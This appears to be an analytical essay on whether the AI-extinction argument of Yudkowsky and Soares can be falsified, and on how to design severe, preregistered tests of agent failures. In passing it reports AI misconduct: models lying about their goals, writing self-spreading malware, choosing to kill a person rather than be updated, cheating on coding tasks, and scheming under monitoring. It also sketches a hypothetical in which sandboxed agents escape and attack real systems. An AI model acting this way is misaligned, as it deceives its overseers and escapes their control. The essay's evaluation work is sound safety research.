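The companion website uses the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red to show how many motives can fit the same training. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, but most likely it would like a mixture of many such things. The website compares this with evolution, which "trained" early humans to reproduce. Sperm and egg banks later made it possible to have hundreds of children, but most people weren't interested.

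Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll asking whether people would pay \$1 to have a million children around the world, each carrying one of the respondent's chromosomes. Since people have 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to about 21,739 children of one's own, yet 48.9% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. They warn against taking the poll too seriously, because Yudkowsky's followers aren't a representative sample and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

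The new situation would differ from training because the AI would be smarter and have more control over its inputs. People with that kind of control invented foods and entertainments their ancestors never encountered. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the difference similarly, as greater power and a broader range of possible actions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to allow this. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they mention Truth Terminal, an AI whose operator connected it to the internet and let it post freely on Twitter.

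They think most motives that could make an AI enjoy acting friendly would have results people couldn't survive if the AI pursued them hard enough. The AI needn't hate anyone; *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* describes human extinction as a side effect of an AI's pursuit of something that looks pointless to us. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they argue that developers must align an AI before it can kill them or resist correction, and that the alignment must then hold in conditions where the AI could do both.

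This claim concerns the first situation in which an AI could kill everyone if it preferred to, much as the earlier prediction about refunds concerned the first Brazilian shop. It is therefore more specific than the claim that an AI fails in some environment. Nobody designs the situation around the AI's decisions, as someone does with the shop that runs a copy of the agent and penalises whatever it does. The claim is also not vacuous, because some possible systems would pass. An AI that did nothing, for example, would be useless but would kill nobody.

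However, the claim gives little basis for distinguishing between the models that companies sell. Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Someone who believes this has little reason to expect one company's superintelligence to be safer than another's. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between present methods and some better method that nobody has found.

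The prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone would be false if one existed that could easily do so and people were still thriving alongside it fifty years later. The prediction is therefore falsifiable, though we cannot test it yet, provided that its defenders agree in advance on how to recognise such an AI. Otherwise they could always say that it was not yet strong enough or was waiting to act. People could observe a refutation, but nobody would survive to record a confirmation. This is the reverse of Popper's example, the claim that white ravens exist, which could be confirmed but never refuted.

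The argument can have content and still be unsound. A review in Lawfare calls the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

### The coworker's cookies

Developers train language models until they act friendly, so Yudkowsky and Soares regard this friendliness as weak evidence about the models' motives. Barnett and colleagues object that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and perhaps most possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous. But they consider the poisoning hypothesis implausible without specific evidence of a plot, and they say the same of the hypothesis that friendly AIs secretly have malicious motives.

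A hypothesis doesn't become likely just because it fits the evidence. If a coworker brings cookies to the office, they could be generous or they could be a poisoner. Both would bring cookies, so the cookies have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely change the odds of poisoning. Those odds start out very low because office workers have had countless chances to poison each other and almost never do it. We have no such record for AIs that could overpower humanity. Friendly behaviour from such an AI also barely changes the odds that it would harm us, but people disagree about what those odds were to begin with.

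S.K., who posted a point-by-point reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that no known model could take over or survive independently of people, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now. S.K. also suggests that developers may train later models less for helpfulness and more for success, so the motives of today's models may be a poor guide to theirs.

A coworker who bakes because they love praise is a closer analogy than the poisoner for what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, since they don't claim that the AI is hiding a wish to kill. The coworker's cookies are safe, and the argument is about what the coworker would do if they became vastly more powerful and could get praise in other ways. Sympathy and conscience restrain most people who love praise, and whether an AI would have anything similar is part of the dispute.

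Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think gradient descent is closer to how a human brain learns. You can reliably predict that someone raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will consider it immoral too. S.K. replies that the same doesn't hold for extramarital sex.

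Direct control over the parameters is a good reason to expect training to shape an AI more precisely than evolution shaped people. But the score can't favour one motive over another if both produce the same outputs on all the training data. The lending example has a similar limit. Someone's views may be predictable while they stay in the culture that taught them, but it is harder to predict whether they would still refuse to charge interest after moving to a country where everyone charges it.

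### Counting motives

If many motives fit the training and most of them are bad, it may seem to follow that an AI will probably have a bad one. This is a *counting argument*, and its conclusion depends on how likely training is to produce each motive. Let $w_m$ be the weight that the training process gives to motive $m$ before we consider whether $m$ fits the data. Then

$$\Pr(\text{bad}\mid\text{fits})=\frac{\sum_{m\ \text{bad and fits}}w_m}{\sum_{m\ \text{fits}}w_m}.$$

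Suppose 1,000 motives fit an AI's behaviour in training and only one is good. If all are weighted equally, the probability that the AI has a bad motive is 99.9%. Now suppose training favours simple motives, halving a motive's weight for each additional bit needed to specify it. If the good motive takes 10 bits and each of the others takes 25, the probability of a bad motive is only about 3%. If the good motive takes 25 bits and each of the others takes 10, the probability of the good motive is about one in 33 million. In this example, the relative complexity of the good motive matters far more than the number of bad ones.

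Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a well-known criticism of such arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that a similar count would show that neural networks can't generalise at all, because far more of the networks that fit the training data fail on new cases than succeed. Networks often do generalise, so something is wrong with the count. It gives every network equal weight, and equal weighting is also why all learners perform equally well on average in Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem.

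In an online debate about this criticism, one participant gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. A defender of the counting argument replied that one can weight the possibilities instead of counting them, and that the bad outcomes still outweigh the good ones under any reasonable weighting.

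The critic then asked why this reasoning didn't also rule out everything that neural networks do well. For example, language models taught to follow instructions with English examples can also follow instructions in other languages. The critic also mentioned CoinRun, where randomising the coin's position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. An enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the agents mostly learned to get the coin.

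The critic seems to have the stronger argument about the count itself. Someone who says that the bad motives dominate under a reasonable weighting should explain which weighting and why, because the dispute is about which weighting to use. But CoinRun doesn't show that training will produce the good motive in general. The repair worked because the researchers could put misplaced coins in the training levels. Developers can't put real opportunities to overpower humanity in training, and a powerful AI might recognise an imitation.

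### Jailbreaks and ordinary inputs

An AI that wants to help and one with stranger motives would behave alike in ordinary conversations, so Yudkowsky and Soares look for differences in unusual ones. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six kinds of case. An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware, though Anthropic said that the final version behaved roughly like other models. In a hypothetical scenario, nine out of ten models from several companies chose to kill a person rather than be updated. The other cases are cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok, extreme flattery, and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. They also point to jailbreaks, which skilled users often find within hours of a model's release.

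Barnett and colleagues reply that jailbreaks show little about superintelligent AIs, because there is no reason to expect anyone to choose such an AI's inputs to make it misbehave. This is a sound objection to using jailbreaks to estimate how *often* an AI will misbehave, because a long enough search finds a failure in almost any system.

Not all the cases involved someone trying to break the model. S.K. notes that Grok's antisemitic posts reportedly followed an xAI employee's instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported.

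A powerful AI might also select unusual inputs for itself. People seek out foods much sweeter than anything their ancestors ate. An AI with control over its surroundings could similarly seek out the situations that best satisfied its motives, and these might be quite unlike its training. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that someone chose because it makes a model break its developer's rules, so it needn't resemble what the model would choose for itself.

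Barnett and colleagues prefer evidence from ordinary use. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in training, often giving them new tools, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. This is good evidence about a wide range of unfamiliar situations, but in all of them the AI is unable to overpower humanity. If the description $\phi$ includes that inability, the situation Yudkowsky and Soares worry about lies outside the support of everything anyone has observed. We can't infer what happens there from more conversations of the same kind without assuming something about how the two situations are related, just as the retailer couldn't learn about Portuguese refund requests from English ones.

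*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that strange motives are a real concern but argues that they are less worrying in AIs with intermediate abilities, which could help make later AIs safe. This is because these intermediate AIs don't need long-term goals that we would be happy to see them pursue extremely hard. For example, an AI with a strange liking for bright colours is much less dangerous if its only goal is to finish painting a barn.

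### Microsoft, dragons and satellites

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the gap between "before" and "after" the greatest difficulty in aligning a superintelligence. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why mistakes would be so serious. When a test pilot dies, colleagues can learn from the crash, but if a superintelligence fails, there might be no one left to learn from it.

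Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a single sharp division. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through similar stages, with developers able to notice and correct problems along the way, as people could if genetic engineering raised human intelligence over many generations. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them and fixed the problems it observed. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly finds an implicit sharp threshold in the book, whose fictional AI, Sable, develops its own goals while working on difficult mathematics.

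In the discussion of that post, a commenter replied that gradual progress might give people a warning, but a situation in which an AI had at least a 95% chance of taking over would still be new. Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy of raising dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues answer that because dragons don't exist, we have no idea whether slow growth would make them safer.

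Both sides could be partly right. Suppose an AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 90%, and this chance rises by ten percentage points a year. The AI behaves perfectly at 10%, 50% and 80%. Its behaviour then changes suddenly when the chance passes 90%, even though its abilities have grown smoothly.

However, AIs can misjudge their chances. If 100 such AIs each independently had a 5% chance of trying too early, the probability of at least one failed attempt would be about 99.4%, so developers would almost certainly get a warning. If all 100 were copies of one model and made exactly the same judgement, the probability would be only 5%. The protection gradual progress gives therefore depends on how varied the AIs are and how well they judge their own abilities.

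Developers would also have to learn the right lesson from a warning. One participant in an online discussion of this point expected smaller failures to come first and to have the same cause as the catastrophic ones, so that people could understand and fix it. Another expected very capable systems to have different kinds of problems, which smaller failures might not reveal. Other technologies offer examples of both patterns, but neither participant has shown which one AI will follow.

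The lack of a complete test doesn't guarantee failure. Satellite engineers can put components in a vacuum chamber and bombard them with radiation, but they can't remove gravity or easily reproduce several years in orbit. Many satellites work the first time, though many fail. The partial tests are so useful because well-tested physics lets engineers predict from the results how components will behave in orbit. Nobody has a comparably reliable theory for using an AI's motives before it can overpower people to predict its behaviour afterwards.

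### Predictions about earlier systems

Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory about how training produces motives predict something about existing AIs, and they call a theory that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable ones friendly, and then claimed that their theory had been compatible with this all along.

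The six kinds of case come closest to meeting the demand, since Yudkowsky and Soares say they are exactly what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is human, noting that Hitler was a real person. S.K. replies that some models' fascination with spirals is harder to explain as human behaviour. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay considers alien preferences irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

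The "human drives" theory is also very flexible. Language models learn from so much human writing that nearly anything they write will have some human precedent. Barnett and colleagues' objection would be stronger if they said in advance which behaviour would count as alien.

A more serious problem is that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly answers as noise but count strange behaviour as evidence for their theory. This is reasonable for ordinary conversations, where both theories predict friendliness. It isn't reasonable for edge cases, because if bad behaviour there makes the theory more likely, good behaviour must make it less likely.

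Suppose you think the theory has a 50% chance of being true. It gives a 90% probability that some difficult test will provoke bad behaviour, and the rival theory gives 60%. If the bad behaviour occurs, your probability should rise to 60%. If it doesn't, your probability should fall to 20%. Bad behaviour has an overall probability of 75%, so the average of the two results is

$$0.75\times60\%+0.25\times20\%=50\%.$$

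The probabilities you might hold after seeing a piece of evidence, weighted by how likely you are to end up at each, must average to the probability you hold now. Otherwise you could predict which way the evidence would move you on average, and you should already have moved. So if what language models do has raised someone's confidence in disaster, they must be able to describe behaviour that would have lowered it.

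Yudkowsky has defended the lack of intermediate predictions by saying that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Barnett called this a cop-out in an earlier forum discussion, but it is true of some things. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, yet the chance that it will survive an hour is $2^{-60}$, about one in $10^{18}$. But an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it should appear in the sky next week.

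The prediction about the atom is convincing because physicists have watched many atoms of the same kind decay. Barnett accepts that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict, but he has seen no good reason to think that AI leads to one predictable endpoint, let alone one in which everybody dies. A commenter on the essay objects that it is silly to answer a logical argument about the future by citing a lack of empirical evidence. But a logical argument can still have a false premise, and we can't tell by logic alone whether most motives that fit the training lead to disaster.

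### Is falsifiability symmetric?

Barnett's complaint about MIRI's lack of predictions led to a debate about what falsifiability is. One participant argued that it is a symmetric relation between two theories. If two theories predict the same observations, no evidence can favour either, so it makes no sense to call only one unfalsifiable.

The participant compared the situation to a dog in a burning room. People who warned that the dog would die also predicted that the fire would grow and the room would get hotter. These predictions distinguish them from people who thought the fire would go out, but not from someone who expected the fire to grow and somehow spare the dog. Similarly, people who warned about AI made predictions that others rejected, such as that general-purpose AI would arrive within our lifetimes. Critics who now accept those predictions but expect a good outcome are in no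 better position to demand further predictions.

Another participant gave a counterexample from religion. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the theory that he will never return, but his not returning tomorrow would refute neither that theory nor its opposite. The first participant replied that each day without his return is still slight evidence against the theory that he will return.

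They turned out to be using different definitions. The first participant meant that some observation we expect to make would favour one theory over the other, while the second meant that some possible observation would logically contradict the theory. Suppose that under theory A an event has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and under theory B it can't occur. One occurrence would refute B, while a year without one multiplies the odds in favour of A by only 0.99. After fifty such years, the odds have fallen to about 61% of what they were. Observations can refute only B here, but any evidence for one theory counts equally against the other.

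The symmetry argument is a fair reply to critics who expect exactly the same AIs as Yudkowsky and Soares until the end. But Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AIs safer by fixing problems as they appear, and they expect the important risks to have precedents in existing systems. Evidence about the next few years could therefore favour one side, even if it couldn't settle what a superintelligence would do.

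Participants in a related discussion pointed out that a claim can be unfalsifiable without being false. One argued that if a claim is unfalsifiable, its opposite is too, so unfalsifiability can't be evidence against either. The opposite is also unfalsifiable if the word means that no evidence bears on the question, but not always in Popper's sense. The claim that a white raven exists is unfalsifiable in his sense, because no number of black ravens rules it out, but finding one white raven would falsify its opposite.

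Another participant suggested being suspicious of claims that are hard to test in practice *and* made with high confidence. This is a more damaging objection to Yudkowsky and Soares than the charge of unfalsifiability. If each of their four premises has a probability of 90% given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is only about 66%. For the argument alone to support a probability of 99%, each premise would need a probability of about 99.7%. Few of the considerations on either side seem strong enough to justify that. But a much lower probability of everyone dying would still be a good reason for caution, so someone can accept this objection and still agree with much of what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend.

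### "This model is aligned"

The same question applies to claims that developers make about their AIs. If "this model is aligned" means that it never behaves badly, one bad action refutes the claim, but no number of good actions can prove it. If a model passes 1,000 out of 1,000 randomly drawn tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar cases is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. The result doesn't limit the failure rate on other kinds of cases.

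A universal claim of this sort is falsifiable, but almost certainly false of any current model. Developers who say that a model is aligned usually mean something weaker about its motives or general tendencies. This weaker claim is harder to refute, because they can blame a bad action on a jailbreak, a badly written instruction or a faulty test, just as a critic can explain a good action as role-play. We have the same problem judging people's motives. A millionaire who gives to charity may be generous, or may only want a stable society in which to enjoy their wealth.

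Barnett and colleagues come close to this when they reply to the six kinds of case by saying that such behaviour is rare and human-like. Both may be true, but Barnett and colleagues should say how common the behaviour would have to become before it counted against their view. They make one riskier claim, that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing AIs, such as flattery and *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). A serious disaster of an entirely new kind would be evidence against that claim.

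Claims about motives can become testable when someone works out how the model's behaviour would differ if they were true. A model that only pretends to share its developer's goals should behave worse when it thinks nobody is checking, while one that really shares them shouldn't. A tester often can't tell whether a particular answer is deceptive, but can compare how often the model misbehaves when it thinks it is being checked and when it thinks it isn't. Studying a network's internals may eventually provide other evidence, as reading the refund agent's code did for the claim about large refunds, but nobody can yet read a large network's motives as easily as a line of ordinary code.

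### If agents under test attacked a live system

The six kinds of case come from conversations, coding tasks and invented scenarios. Suppose instead that a company gives several hundred agents a cybersecurity test and isolates them from the internet. The agents find a way out, communicate with one another, and break into another company's real systems. Investigators conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

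Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly cite this as a case in which capable agents did something their developers didn't intend or want. It would also be harder to dismiss as play-acting, because the agents broke into real systems.

But the incident would also fit what Barnett and colleagues expect. Trying to discover how a test is scored is more like reward hacking, which they name as a plausible risk, than like a plan to kill people. The agents would be at an intermediate stage, able to break into a company but not to overpower humanity, so people could investigate and strengthen their controls. If such an incident were about equally likely under both theories, it would provide little evidence for one over the other. It would still be evidence against the view that training for helpfulness is enough to keep agents within their authority.

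It also would not provide a rate of failure, because that would require knowing how many comparable evaluations ended without an incident. Several hundred agents that communicate with one another can't be counted as independent trials. Cybersecurity evaluations also ask agents to break into systems, so an agent that attacks the wrong one is still doing something close to its task. If it mistook a real system for part of the exercise, it misjudged where the test ended, which is different from knowingly exceeding its authority.

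Suppose the company then strengthens its safeguards, and another agent later gets past them but does less damage. Barnett and colleagues could say that the company caught a smaller problem early, while Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the first repair hadn't been enough. Two incidents with different agents in different settings couldn't show whether such failures were becoming rarer.

An incident like this would weaken the assumption that developers can safely measure dangerous abilities by isolating agents from the outside world, because the agents would be able to get around that isolation. For example, testing an agent on an imitation power grid is safe only if the agent can't reach the real grid from inside the test.

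## How to state a claim of failure that could prove false

Suppose the critic worries that the refund agent will take powers nobody gave it. The warning "the agent will exceed its authority out of distribution" has the same faults as the earlier ones, because no result could count against it. A better version is "in at least 5% of environments drawn from this class, the agent grants itself permissions it was not given". Whether this could prove false depends on what the critic means by "this class" and on several other details.

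The critic has in mind a situation that never arose in training, when the agent always had every permission it needed. In the retailer's new shops, it will sometimes lack one, such as permission to refund gift-card orders. A badly configured settings page will let it add the permission itself, though a conscientious clerk would ask a manager instead.

### The parts of a complete claim

The table lists what the critic has to specify, and what the critic could say after a clean test if that part were missing.

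| Part | In the refund claim | What the critic could say if it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | The retailer's own refund training | "The underlying model had seen shops like these, so they weren't out-of-distribution." |
| Kind of difference | The agent lacks a permission it needs and could add it | "I meant a different sort of unfamiliar shop." |
| Environment class and weighting | Mock shops from a published generator, with stated probabilities | "It would have failed in a shop you didn't draw." |
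| Failure standard | The agent changes an access setting, or tries to, without approval from a manager | "It asked for more access, and that is already overreach." |
| Comparison system | The retailer's previous agent, which should do this in under 1% of shops | "Any agent would pass a test that easy." |
| Predicted rate | At least 5% of shops | "I only said that it could happen." |
| Refuting result | No failures in 60 independent draws | "Sixty shops are too few." |

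Farquhar and Gal's template for stating the scope of a shift covers the reference distribution and the kind of difference from it. The rest of a claim of failure depends on what the critic wants to predict.

The weighting can determine whether the claim is true. Suppose the agent takes permissions in a quarter of the shops where a customer is threatening to sue, and in no others. The failure rate is then 5% if a fifth of the generator's shops have such a customer, but 0.5% if only one in fifty does.

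The comparison system keeps the critic from blaming the agent for a fault in the shop. If every available agent uses the open settings page in a third of shops, the retailer should fix the page, and the result gives no reason to prefer another agent.

The claim must also include the unit being counted. Here a shop counts as one failure if the agent oversteps at least once in 50 requests. An agent with a 0.1% chance of overstepping on each request, independently of the others, would fail in about 4.9% of shops, so "0.1%" and "4.9%" could describe the same agent. Developers' published counts also use different units. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares an OpenAI result based on repeated attempts at one task with an Anthropic result that counts tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. It would be a mistake to treat both counts as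 numbers of independent trials.

### Severe tests

A clean test refutes the critic's claim only if the agent would probably have failed it had the claim been true. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls such a test *severe*. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2026) writes that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. She developed the idea from Popper's, using the error rates of statistical tests to measure severity.

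Suppose the retailer runs the agent in 60 shops where it has every permission it needs, and it takes no others. This result fits the retailer's view that the agent respects its limits. But an agent that took permissions whenever it lacked one it needed would almost certainly have produced the same result, so the retailer's view has not passed a severe test.

Comparing the retailer's view with a weak rival doesn't help either. In an example Mayo discusses, someone sees one white swan and compares "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black". The swan rules out the second hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the first is infinite, yet nobody has checked whether the true figure is 30%. Similarly, one shop where the agent behaves well refutes "it always takes permissions" but is little evidence about whether it does so in 5% of shops.

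The test must also be able to detect failure. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the harmful ability, to measure how often the test elicits it. The retailer could instruct a copy of the agent to take permissions and run it in the mock shops. If the logs reveal only 60% of the thefts, an agent that takes permissions in 5% of shops will appear to do so in 3%. The probability that 60 shops all appear clean is then $0.97^{60}$, or about 16%, so a clean result would no longer be much evidence against the claim. The retailer would need 99 clean shops to bring that probability below 5%.

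### Sixty draws and three hundred

Assume that the logs reveal every failure and that the draws are independent. If the claim is true, the agent fails in each shop with a probability of at least 0.05, so

$$\Pr(\text{no failures in 60 draws})\leq 0.95^{60}\approx 0.046.$$

A clean result is therefore unlikely if the critic is right, so both sides can agree beforehand to treat it as a refutation, accepting a 4.6% risk of rejecting a true claim. At the lower standard of 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 clean runs are enough to bound the failure rate below 5%, or 77 runs if one of them fails.

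The critic and the retailer also need a rule for the other possible results. If the true failure rate is 5%, 60 draws would produce at most one failure about 19% of the time, so a single failure doesn't refute the claim. Seven or more failures would occur only about 3% of the time at that rate, and less often at a lower one, so that result would support the critic. One to six failures would not settle the question.

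A fairly good agent will often fail this test. One that takes permissions in 1% of shops has about a 55% chance of completing 60 shops without a failure. With 300 draws, the retailer can allow up to eight failures and still refute the 5% claim, because an agent with a 5% failure rate would do that well only about 3.4% of the time. An agent with a 1% failure rate would pass more than 99% of the time.

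If there are no failures at all in 300 draws, a stronger conclusion follows. After $n$ clean draws, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which is about 0.99% for $n=300$. Surgeons use the approximation $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to doctors who read reports of operations without complications. The bound means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is below 1% with 95% probability, which would also depend on what the retailer believed before the test.

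This assumes that the 300 shops are independent. If the generator fills in 12 templates 25 times each, shops from the same template will tend to give the same result. A standard correction, which Kaur describes, divides the number of cases by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $\rho=0.1$, the 300 shops count as about 88 independent shops, and the upper bound rises to roughly 3.3%. Kaur warns that this is a first approximation, but a retailer who ignored the templates would clearly claim too much.

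### Writing the plan down first

The probability of 0.046 applies to one test with a fixed number of draws. Suppose the retailer sees one failure in 60 shops, tests 33 more, and declares success if none of those fail. One failure in 93 would refute the 5% claim if the retailer had planned 93 draws from the start. But this retailer would also have stopped at 60 with no failures, so an agent with a 5% failure rate had two ways to pass and about a 7.3% chance of doing so. Further extensions would raise that chance.

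Many Bayesian statisticians would object that one failure in 93 is the same evidence whatever the retailer meant to do next. They judge evidence by how probable each hypothesis makes the observed results. Mayo replies that this approach ignores how easily a flexible procedure can produce a favourable result. The critic and the retailer don't have to settle this dispute, because a fixed plan has a known error rate and a Bayesian can also use its results.

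*Preregistration* means recording such a plan before seeing the results. Here the plan would specify the agent's version, the generator, the number of draws, the scoring rule, and what to do if a mock shop crashes. The agent has to be fixed before anybody draws the shops, as in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's tests on fresh requirements. Otherwise the retailer could train the agent on those shops. If the claim also depends on a held-out property, the plan should include a leakage audit.

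Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. His own preregistered study tested six models in four configurations, with 60,112 scored evaluations. He found that using a keyword rule to recognise refusals, instead of a language-model judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Without preregistration, a researcher could have chosen between the two methods after seeing the results and reported almost opposite conclusions.

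Gringras's study also shows that preregistration allows honest corrections. After registering, he realised that the questions he had chosen to test flattery didn't test a safety property. He added a proper flattery benchmark in a public addendum and kept the original questions as a control. Readers can see what he changed and decide whether it matters.

Developers also need to set score thresholds before running a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, requires them to say whether they chose their thresholds before or after the test. In one of its examples, a developer preregisters that a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill. The two outcomes needn't be equally informative, as long as the developer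 says so in advance.

A public plan also makes it harder to repeat a test until it succeeds. Chen and colleagues froze each AI agent's description of its training method before any results came in, but some agents still resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A retailer who ran the 60-shop test ten times on an agent with a 5% failure rate would have about a 38% chance of at least one run with no failures.

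### What the clean draws leave open

The 300 clean draws bound the failure rate only in the class the critic specified. An agent that never takes a permission worth \$50 but always takes access to a bank's payment system would pass all of these tests. More generally, Kaur imagines that all the failures occur in a region that the test almost never samples but real use almost always reaches. The test result doesn't rule this out. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for AI agents rely on assumptions about how results carry over from the test to real use, and that audits don't test those assumptions.

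The same draws would also probably miss very rare failures inside the class. If the agent takes permissions in one shop in 10,000, 300 draws have only a 3% chance of including a failure. By Kaur's figures, bounding the rate below one in 10,000 takes nearly 30,000 trials without a failure, and bounding it below one in 100,000 takes nearly 300,000. Even 300 draws can be impractical. If each draw needed a realistic company that took a team a week to build, 300 would take one team almost six years.

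Kaur doesn't conclude that clean results are worthless. For a benchmark of 520 independent prompts, a clean result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.005% over 0.01% by only about 1.03 to 1. Because a clean result can be much weaker evidence about a rare failure than about a common one, a developer who reports it should say which rates it excludes.

### Turning a future environment into features

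Yudkowsky and Soares's four-premise argument concerns an environment that nobody can fully describe, but people who make such arguments say how it would differ from training. The AI would have less oversight, more power and new options, and it could tell tests from reality. If the danger comes from these features, each should have some effect on present systems.

The prediction for oversight is that an agent takes unauthorised permissions more often when it thinks nobody reads the logs. A tester can safely vary this belief in the mock shops by telling the agent in a random half of them that a manager reviews its actions. A complete claim might be that the agent takes unauthorised permissions in at least 5% of unmonitored shops and at most 1% of monitored ones. If it took none in sixty unmonitored shops, that would refute the first half of the claim.

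In a related experiment, *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in 400 scenarios where they use software tools. The experiment varied whether an agent had a long-term goal beyond its task, whether it was under pressure, how much advice it had on pursuing the goal, and whether anyone monitored it. It measured how often agents *schemed*, meaning they secretly pursued a goal their user didn't want. Telling agents that someone was watching them didn't reduce scheming. For three commercial models, the rate rose slightly, from 77% to 82%, from 71% to 76%, and from 63% to 69%.

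This counts against the simple prediction, but not strongly. The models are old, and Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it. Their judge was also a language model. On a sample labelled by people, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03% and its recall was 100%. If these figures are right, the judge never correctly cleared an agent of scheming in that sample. The measured rates of scheming therefore deserve little trust, though a comparison between settings may still be valid if the judge errs equally in each. Ruan and colleagues suggest that monitoring may have drawn the agents' attention to the conflict. That explanation came after the results, so it needs its own test, perhaps with a notice that mentions monitoring only as routine.

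If power matters to an agent's choice, the agent should be more willing to take a permission that gives it more control. A tester could offer the authority to refund up to \$50 in some mock shops and control of the whole company's accounts in others. This is safe as long as the money is imaginary and the agent can't get out of the mock shop. If the permissions are real, the retailer should offer only those that couldn't lose it more than it can afford.

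To test a claim about new options, the tester can keep a tool out of training, such as one that starts additional copies of the agent. The prediction is that the agent will misuse this tool more often than an equally useful tool from training. If it misuses both equally often, novelty isn't the problem. The test is safe with simulated tools, under the same condition about containment.

If an agent behaves differently in reality because it can tell tests from reality, it should behave worse when a test contains fewer giveaways. We can check this safely by adding and removing giveaways at random, as before, although a very capable agent may recognise even the best imitation of reality.

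Small effects would take many prompts to detect. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts in each group. The critic should therefore say how large an effect to expect.

### When features matter only together

Testing the features separately might miss the danger if an agent misbehaves only when it has both less oversight and more power. For example, each feature alone might raise the failure rate from 1% to 2%, while the two together raise it to 20%. Adding the separate effects would give an expected rate of only 3%.

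This could well happen, but the tester can try combinations too. Four features that are each either present or absent give 16 combinations, so drawing 60 mock shops from each would take 960 shops. If the critic thinks that all four features are necessary, 60 shops with all four are enough to test a predicted rate of 5%. Ten features would give 1,024 combinations, which is probably too many to test. But six carefully chosen combinations can cover every setting of every pair of features, which would take 360 shops. They could still miss a failure that needs three features at once.

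Ruan and colleagues found a less dramatic result for two of their factors than the one in the example. Pressure alone raised scheming by 2 to 8.5 percentage points, and adding it to a long-term goal made little difference. They tried seven set-ups, not every combination, so other factors might still reinforce one another.

A critic could use this objection to avoid refutation indefinitely, by saying after each test that finds no failure that another feature was also necessary. Stating in advance which combination of features should produce the failure prevents this. The critic may still propose a more complicated combination later, but that is a new claim, and the test result still counts against the old one.

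A feature's effects may also differ between models. Gringras gave several models the same flattery questions, first directly and then through software that splits a task among several copies of the model. With the software, the share of answers that avoided flattery fell by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4. A result about oversight in this year's refund agent is therefore only weak evidence about its successor, and the retailer should repeat the test on each new model.

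### The feature that nobody can try

The harder objection is that no combination includes a situation where an AI can actually succeed at taking over, because no acceptable test could allow it. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that researchers cannot ethically "test to failure" when a failure could harm a whole civilisation, so they have to rely on sparse and indirect evidence.

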